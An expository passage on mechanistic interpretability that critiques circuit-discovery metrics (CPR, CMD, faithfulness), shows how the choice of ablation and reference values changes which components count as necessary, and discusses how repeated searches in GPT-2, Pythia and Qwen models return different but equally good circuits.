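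Circuits small enough for a person to read therefore have little effect on the CMD score. Suppose one method reproduces GPT-2 small's behaviour perfectly with 32 edges, while another recovers none of it with 325 edges and all of it with 650. Their CMD scores would be 0.00 and 0.01. The twentyfold difference in size would matter a great deal to anyone looking for a minimal circuit, but the difference in scores is no larger than the gap between neighbouring entries in a results table.

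Averaging can also give crossing curves the same score. If families A and B start at zero, pass through the points in the table and reach 100% with all 100 units, both have a CPR of 0.91 and a CMD of 0.09. But A is much better for someone who needs 80% and much worse for someone who needs 95%.

A competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the same scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams.

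- One team combined existing methods. Its best entry averaged the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores.
- Another kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to select edges from them. It found that the same edge could help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, so it dropped edges whose sign was unstable. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges that help most, and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimisation method.
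- The third scored whole paths from input to output.

The second team's method did especially well on CMD, scoring 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. These are small improvements on EAP-IG over inputs, whose scores of 0.03 and 0.02 were already close to the best possible. The method did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14. The first team's combined method had the best CPR scores, including 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

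A CPR above 1 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The highest value is 3.20, for EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model. The full model has a weight of one quarter in the score and a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of almost 4.

The combined method has a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small as well as a CPR of 2.43. These scores must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. The method presumably selects edges by how much they help when the goal is a high CPR, and by the absolute size of their effect when the goal is a low CMD. Even for one behaviour in one model, the best circuit of a given size depends on which score the researcher wants to optimise.

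### Faithfulness above 100%

The invented families become steadily more faithful as they grow, up to 100%, but real circuits may not. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how models handle sentences that are ambiguous partway through. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can be a complete sentence or continue with "was too long".

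Hanna and Mueller used features from sparse autoencoders as their units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a component's output as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a long list. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. For Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, each list has 32,768 features. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much each feature affects the difference in probability between the two continuations, and kept those with an effect above 0.1, or above 0.12 for Gemma-2.

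| Model | Ambiguity | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

The formula is the same as the benchmark's, except that it takes the ratio for each sentence and then averages. Hanna and Mueller think the 3.48 probably means that the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the other reading. When they lowered the cutoff and let in more features, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2.

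A fidelity threshold has to limit faithfulness from above as well as from below, because a partial circuit can exceed the full model's logit difference. Suppose one feature contributes +3.0 to the logit difference, a second contributes −1.5, and fifty others contribute −0.01 each, so the full model's logit difference is 1.0. If the search adds features in order of absolute size, the circuit is 300% faithful with one feature, 150% with two and 100% with all 52. With a threshold of at least 80%, the search would stop after the first feature, whereas getting within 10 percentage points of 100% would take 42 features.

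The sizes of the circuits in the table were not set by a fidelity threshold. Hanna and Mueller chose Gemma-2's higher cutoff so that the circuit would fit on a page and have a reasonable number of features to label by hand. The counts also understate how much of the model was running during the test. Every feature in Pythia-70M's embedding and first layer, and in Gemma-2's first three layers, stayed on whether or not it was in the circuit.

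These circuits are far from faithful, but they contain parts that affect the model's behavior. When Hanna and Mueller turned up the features that detect subjects, turned off those that detect objects and adjusted those that detect the ends of clauses, Pythia-70M switched from one reading of "signed the bill" to the other. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each kind. A faithfulness score far from 1 can therefore indicate that a circuit is missing parts without indicating that the parts it has do nothing.

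### The indirect-object circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their circuit, but the score depends on the test. It rises well above 100% when the experimenter knocks out the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads. Miller and colleagues found that several smaller choices also change the score.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences and then compared the circuit's average with the model's. Miller and colleagues think it more natural to take the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's for each sentence and then average the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1.0 and 5.0 and the circuit's are 3.0 on both. The averages are equal, so the first method gives a faithfulness of 100%. The ratios are 300% and 60%, so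 the second gives 180%. In the real data, some sentences score over 10,000% and few are close to 100%.

The score also rises with the number of sentences averaged for the mean ablation, and Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only by averaging over about four. They suspect an oversight in the published code, which divides the requested number of sentences among all the templates. They suggest that the score rises because an average over a few sentences is still weighted towards particular names and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average only removes information. Sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") also score consistently higher.

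The size of the reference set can determine whether a component is necessary. Suppose the fidelity threshold is 85%, a circuit scores 87% with a small reference set and 100% with a large one, and removing a certain head lowers the score by 5 points in both cases. With the small set, the circuit falls to 82% without the head, so the head is necessary. With the large set, it still scores 95%, so the head is dispensable.

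The type of ablation also affects which heads count as necessary. The mean ablation in the indirect-object study removes information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next, so a head that supplies only the latter looks unnecessary. Under zero ablation, the same head becomes necessary. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the task's definition, so a set of prompts has no best circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual inputs. If the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is different from explaining why it produces the right name at all.

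A search method can look worse than it is when it uses a different ablation from the one that defines the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on compiled transformers. They defined the correct circuit as the edges that are necessary under zero ablation, but the searches replaced outputs with values from corrupted inputs. An edge that carries the same information on every input is necessary under zero ablation, but replacing its value with one from a corrupted input has no effect. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the ablation used in the search, and changed the two methods that removed nodes to remove edges instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

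In a third case, Neel Nanda and others identified a part of Pythia-2.8B that lets the model name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Their test used mean ablation outside the circuit. Replacing the means with values from another prompt reduces the circuit's accuracy to zero. Ablating the whole model with mean values leaves accuracy at 33%, the rate for guessing. Using values from another athlete's prompt leaves it at 0%, because they steer the model towards that athlete's sport. Ablating only the circuit destroys performance under both methods, so the evidence that the model needs this part holds up better than the evidence that the part is enough. Miller and colleagues note that the original study only set out to find where the model recalls the fact.

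A commenter on their post was more optimistic, arguing that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. The commenter recommended zero ablation for asking how to reproduce the behaviour from scratch, and averaging the results over many replacement values for asking about typical behaviour. This is reasonable as long as papers state the question. Readers who are told only that a head is necessary can't tell what removing it would do, because they also need the threshold, the replacement value and the way of averaging.

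### Sixty-seven heads and their replacement values

Replacement values had a large effect in the in-context-learning study by Gao and Gao. They had identified 67 attention heads in Qwen3-4B as the parts that label a new sentence by analogy with examples in the prompt. To test this, they kept these heads and the late feed-forward sublayers, and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. They did this only at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, and ran the whole model normally at all earlier positions. The test therefore covers how the model reads the examples it has stored, but not how it stores them.

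Gao and Gao first replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. The margin between the right label and the wrong one fell from 0.55 to −0.88 when the labels were symbols such as "foo" and "bar", and from 1.13 to −0.79 when they were rare made-up words. Random sets of 67 heads did about as well, and so did keeping no heads. They explain that this method gives about a thousand heads output values far from anything the late layers normally receive, so the test can't distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones.

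They then used reference values from prompts like the ones under test, either averaged or taken from a single other prompt. By this time they had removed heads one at a time to look for any they had missed, and had added 12, for a total of 79. A later search with ordinary words as labels added 110 more. The table gives the margins calculated from their reported changes.

| Heads kept | Reference value | Margin, symbols | Margin, rare words |
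|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | None | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 67 | Average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| 79 | Average over matched prompts | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 79 | One matched prompt | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | Average over matched prompts | 1.48 | 2.76 |
| 189 | One matched prompt | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | One matched prompt | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The paper doesn't report the original 67 heads alone under the matched references, so we can't separate the effect of the 12 extra heads from that of the new reference values. But the random and empty sets now do clearly worse than the chosen heads, as a useful test requires.

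Gao and Gao's data contained the same sentences under two pairs of labels. An early version of the test took the replacement from the same sentences under the other pair, so it carried information about the right answer. In that version, the 79-head circuit exceeded the model's margin on symbols by 0.49. With the error fixed, the circuit fell short of it by 0.28.

Which of these circuits is faithful depends on the goal. Gao and Gao count the 189-head circuit as complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because it does at least as well as the full model even with the other heads removed. Many of those other heads lower the margin, so removing them raises it. But on symbols, the 189 heads overshoot the model's margin by 0.89, which is further from the model than keeping no heads, which falls short by 0.69. The same holds for rare words (1.26 and 0.95). The 189-head circuit would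 score better on a metric like CPR, and the 79-head circuit would score better on one like CMD.

The cutoff for single heads also matters. When Gao and Gao removed the 640 heads of the first 20 layers one at a time, 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02. Only one lowered it by more than 0.03, their cutoff for picking out heads. Yet removing all the unnamed heads in those layers together lowers the margin by 0.16 on symbols and 0.29 on rare words, more than half the shortfall of the 79-head circuit. Like the fifty weak edges that ACDC deletes one by one, these heads have little effect individually but a much larger effect as a group.

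Gao and Gao say that their circuit isn't minimal, and that no single reader or brake is necessary. Whether a head is necessary also depends on the threshold. The largest losses from removing one head are 0.14 and 0.12, for two heads that encode the class of the new sentence, and 0.09, for a reader. All three heads would be necessary with a tolerance of 0.05, but none would be with a tolerance of 0.2.

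Gao and Gao attribute the large number of heads sharing the work to each head's limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer's score, so a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven. They therefore report populations of heads instead of a minimal list, and describe each population by the direction it reads or writes in the network's internal space. By this argument, a circuit needs more than one head writing the answer, but there could still be a minimal set of, say, forty heads at a given threshold, which Gao and Gao didn't search for.

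One of their experiments bears on whether listing the individual readers is unnecessary detail. If the twenty readers contributed interchangeably to a single total, amplifying a few should make up for losing the rest. Knocking out seventeen of them lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare words. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the loss only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao infer that the seventeen carry information that the three lack. If so, an explanation that gave only the total would be incomplete. But the large multipliers may have pushed the later layers outside their normal range, so a fairer test would keep the total fixed and change only how the heads divide it.

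## When many different small circuits pass the same tests

Even with a fixed threshold and ablation method, a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour, and each can pass every test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow averages scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit, so it has no step that could reveal a second. If two circuits are equally good, the edges found in only one of them may be unnecessary detail.

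### Every circuit in a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They ran each circuit with all other nodes and edges removed, and called it perfect if it got every validation input right. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret these by assigning a logic gate to each neuron, and found an average of 536 consistent assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

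As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

The 85 circuits include large ones as well as small ones, so two circuits that differ only by an idle neuron count separately. Requiring subset-minimality would shorten the list but might not reduce it to one circuit. In the XOR example of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, five of the 16 faithful circuits were subset-minimal. Choosing the smallest is a weak way to break the tie, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but say that someone would need to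 show why the problem disappears at scale.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models perform a copying task in which they should predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". Each input has five random words, the target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again.

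The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words are in Pythia's training text. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that samples words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The four larger models get at least 93% of the sequences right in every band, and their circuits keep at least 80% of that accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model leaves at most one correct answer in 225. The table shows how much the circuits overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

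| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits found for one band of word frequency work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words are bigger. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude from these differences that the models process rare and common words differently.

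Repeated searches within one band also find very different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges recur in all three runs. Yet a circuit from one run is about as accurate on another run's test sequences as on its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

One exception to these averages is the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two lower-frequency bands get 92% on the higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands get only 72% on the lower ones. The larger circuits seem to contain edges that matter little for common words but more for rare ones, which would make those edges unnecessary only for some inputs.

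The study's headline figure is that band-specific edges, defined as those found in only one condition, are 81–97% as useful on other bands as on their own. The researchers measured this by adding a band's specific edges to the edges shared by all five conditions and recording the gain in accuracy. But in every model the gain equals the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit (76 percentage points in the largest model), so the test seems to have added all of the circuit's remaining edges. Elsewhere the paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The 81–97% figure is therefore good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

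### The core that most circuits share

The paper calls the edges that appear in all five conditions the universal core. Run alone, this core recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. A looser core, which includes every edge that appears in at least three conditions, closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models.

Interchangeable routes may explain why the two cores perform so differently. Suppose one step of the computation can use either of two routes, and each circuit keeps one at random. The chance that all five circuits keep the same route is 1 in 16, so the universal core usually contains neither. But at least three of the five must keep the same route, so the looser core always contains one.

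If five searches each picked at random among three equally good routes, the circuits would split two, two and one 37% of the time, and the looser core would then contain no route either. The looser core's success therefore suggests that the searches don't pick at random among many equally good routes.

The universal core also contains parts that make sense for copying. In the 1.4B model, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer, as induction heads are expected to do. This check is useful because a part can appear in every circuit without having much to do with the task.

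Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, across six tasks and five models, and collected the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the inputs. These parts typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one input when the units were whole heads and feed-forward blocks, but 4% when the units were single neurons.

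But the coarse circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method. The neuron circuits were much more specific. So the size of the shared core depends on how finely the model is divided, and a large core may consist of general-purpose parts that every task needs.

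### Keeping components or keeping edges

The same circuit can look much better or worse depending on which other parts of the network the experimenter leaves running. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit.

- In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their values from the real input.
- In source-level evaluation, if a component has at least one selected edge, all of its outgoing edges carry their real values.

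If a search selected only one outgoing edge of a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, source-level evaluation would also leave the head's other 408 outgoing edges active.

The universal core of the 1.4B model has an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap is 22 points in the 70M model. The researchers recommend using edge-level evaluation as the main measure and treating source-level results as an upper bound.

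This fits the advice of Miller and colleagues to test a circuit in the units used to describe it. The 97% would be a fair score for a circuit described as a list of components, although that circuit would also have many more edges. Another interpretation of the gap is that the core's components are enough for the task if their connections stay intact. In that case, some of the variation among the 15 circuits for this model may come from which of those connections the search happened to keep, and an explanation in terms of components would leave that variation out.

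### A task with two real mechanisms

The finding that circuits transfer between bands is meaningful only if the method can detect differences. To check that it can, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue word at the start of the prompt indicating which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must copy, as in the main task. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

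Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers removed the attention heads and then the feed-forward blocks in the last three layers. In six models, losing the heads impaired copying but not the table, and losing the feed-forward blocks did the reverse, so these models use different parts for the two rules.

In these models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms this distinct, but the control doesn't show that it would detect subtler ones in a model trained on ordinary text.

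The researchers also tested the bands without circuits, by replacing the model's internal state at the last position with its state on a sequence from another band. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the result is better evidence that a model represents answers the same way across bands than that it computes them by the same steps.

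A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are". The circuits again transferred between bands, and the three-of-five core recovered nearly all of their accuracy, but this time circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

The researchers list several limits. They studied one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input, and they relied mainly on ACDC. Each edge was either in or out of a circuit for all token positions, so the test couldn't detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. They didn't look for differences among the features inside a component. They ran only three searches per condition because the 75 extractions took about 736 GPU-hours.

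### Which branches a search drops

Repeated searches disagree partly because a component can have interchangeable inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted a component's incoming edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates and worked out which gates each kind of search can recover.

Most searches, including ACDC, use noising. They corrupt edges in a run on the real input and keep the edges whose corruption changes the output. A denoising search instead runs the model on the corrupted input, restores real values along edges, and keeps the edges that bring the behaviour back. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ both feed $B$, and a greedy search tests their edges in turn.

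| Gate at $B$ | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Keeps both, since corrupting either one stops $B$ | Keeps one, since restoring the first alone does nothing |
| OR | Keeps one, since corrupting the first alone does nothing | Keeps both, since restoring either one is enough |
| ADDER | Keeps both | Keeps both |

A greedy noising search and learned masks both keep only one edge of an OR gate. The edge they keep depends on the order of testing in the search and on the starting values of the masks. The resulting circuit is smaller and just as faithful, but it is incomplete because the full model can still use the dropped branch.

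Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both a noising and a denoising search and comparing the results. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches need to return about the same number of edges, because otherwise many ADDER edges are misclassified.

They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, while the two were about equally faithful when run alone. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. With Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task, two 1,000-edge circuits differed on about 90 fewer edges on average. Two circuits of that size can differ on up to 2,000 edges, so OR gates may explain only a small part of the disagreement.

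### Are the differing edges needless detail?

An edge that appears in one good circuit but not in another might do nothing, in which case no explanation needs it. It might also be one of several interchangeable routes, or one of many weak edges from which the search picked arbitrarily. In the copying study, edges found in only one condition tend to be marginal. When the researchers ranked edges by a different method, EAP-IG, 59–84% of these ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

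Interchangeable and weak edges aren't idle, because the circuit would fail if all of them were removed. It needs at least one route, or enough weak edges to reach a certain total, but it doesn't matter which ones. Naming particular edges is needlessly specific, like calling Sophie's chip scarlet when it only needs to be red. A minimal circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate wrongly implies that the behaviour depends on that branch in particular, and it leaves out the other branch.

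The shared core avoids some of this arbitrariness because the researchers recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that most of them select. This is a sensible way to remove noise, and the core is a reasonable short explanation of how the intact model copies a word. But if two routes are equally good, a majority vote will keep only one, so the core can have the same two faults as a single circuit.

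Describing the whole class of circuits would avoid both faults, but listing every member is impractical. If a behaviour needs a fixed set of edges and one route from each of ten groups of three routes, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ minimal circuits. A description can cover all of them in a few lines by listing the fixed edges and the ten groups and stating that one route from each group is enough. This explains the behaviour better than either the core or any single circuit, because it states what the behaviour requires and where the model has alternatives. Gao and Gao describe populations of heads in a similar way.

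### The case for reporting redundant routes

One objection is that the groups themselves are part of the mechanism, so an explanation should list their members. Chen, Yang and colleagues offer some support for this in their comparison of the gates that ACDC found with the published indirect-object circuit. Nearly all of the edges entering an OR gate came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head. We would expect less order if the extra edges were only noise from the search.

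Knowing the different circuits also matters to anyone who wants to change the model. Suppose one task uses a certain edge and another task works only without it. If the edge is one branch of an OR gate in the first task, it can be removed safely because the other branch still works, but a researcher who has only a minimal circuit wouldn't know this. Removing a behaviour altogether requires knowing every route that can produce it.

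This objection is correct for explanations of how a model responds to damage or editing, but not for the narrower question of why the intact model gives its answer. It also doesn't support reporting one minimal circuit, because that circuit leaves out the redundancy too.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that language models normally have separate mechanisms for the same task, not only backups that take over after damage. Their search penalizes reusing edges from circuits it has already found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. They also found a circuit with three edges, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of those edges.

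However, their results make it doubtful that the two large circuits are independent routes. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges active, along with most of the network, but accuracy falls to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the second circuit can do the task only when most of the network is switched off. In the first case the circuits have a common core, and in the second we learn little from the result about the intact model. The 96 edges are also about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share, even though the search was meant to avoid overlap.

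The copying study makes a weaker claim about this kind of redundancy. It finds direct evidence that searches are unstable and that different small circuits can do the same job, but not that the model itself has several independent pathways. To show that, a researcher would need to remove several circuits, both separately and together. If the pathways are independent, the model should keep working until all of them are removed.
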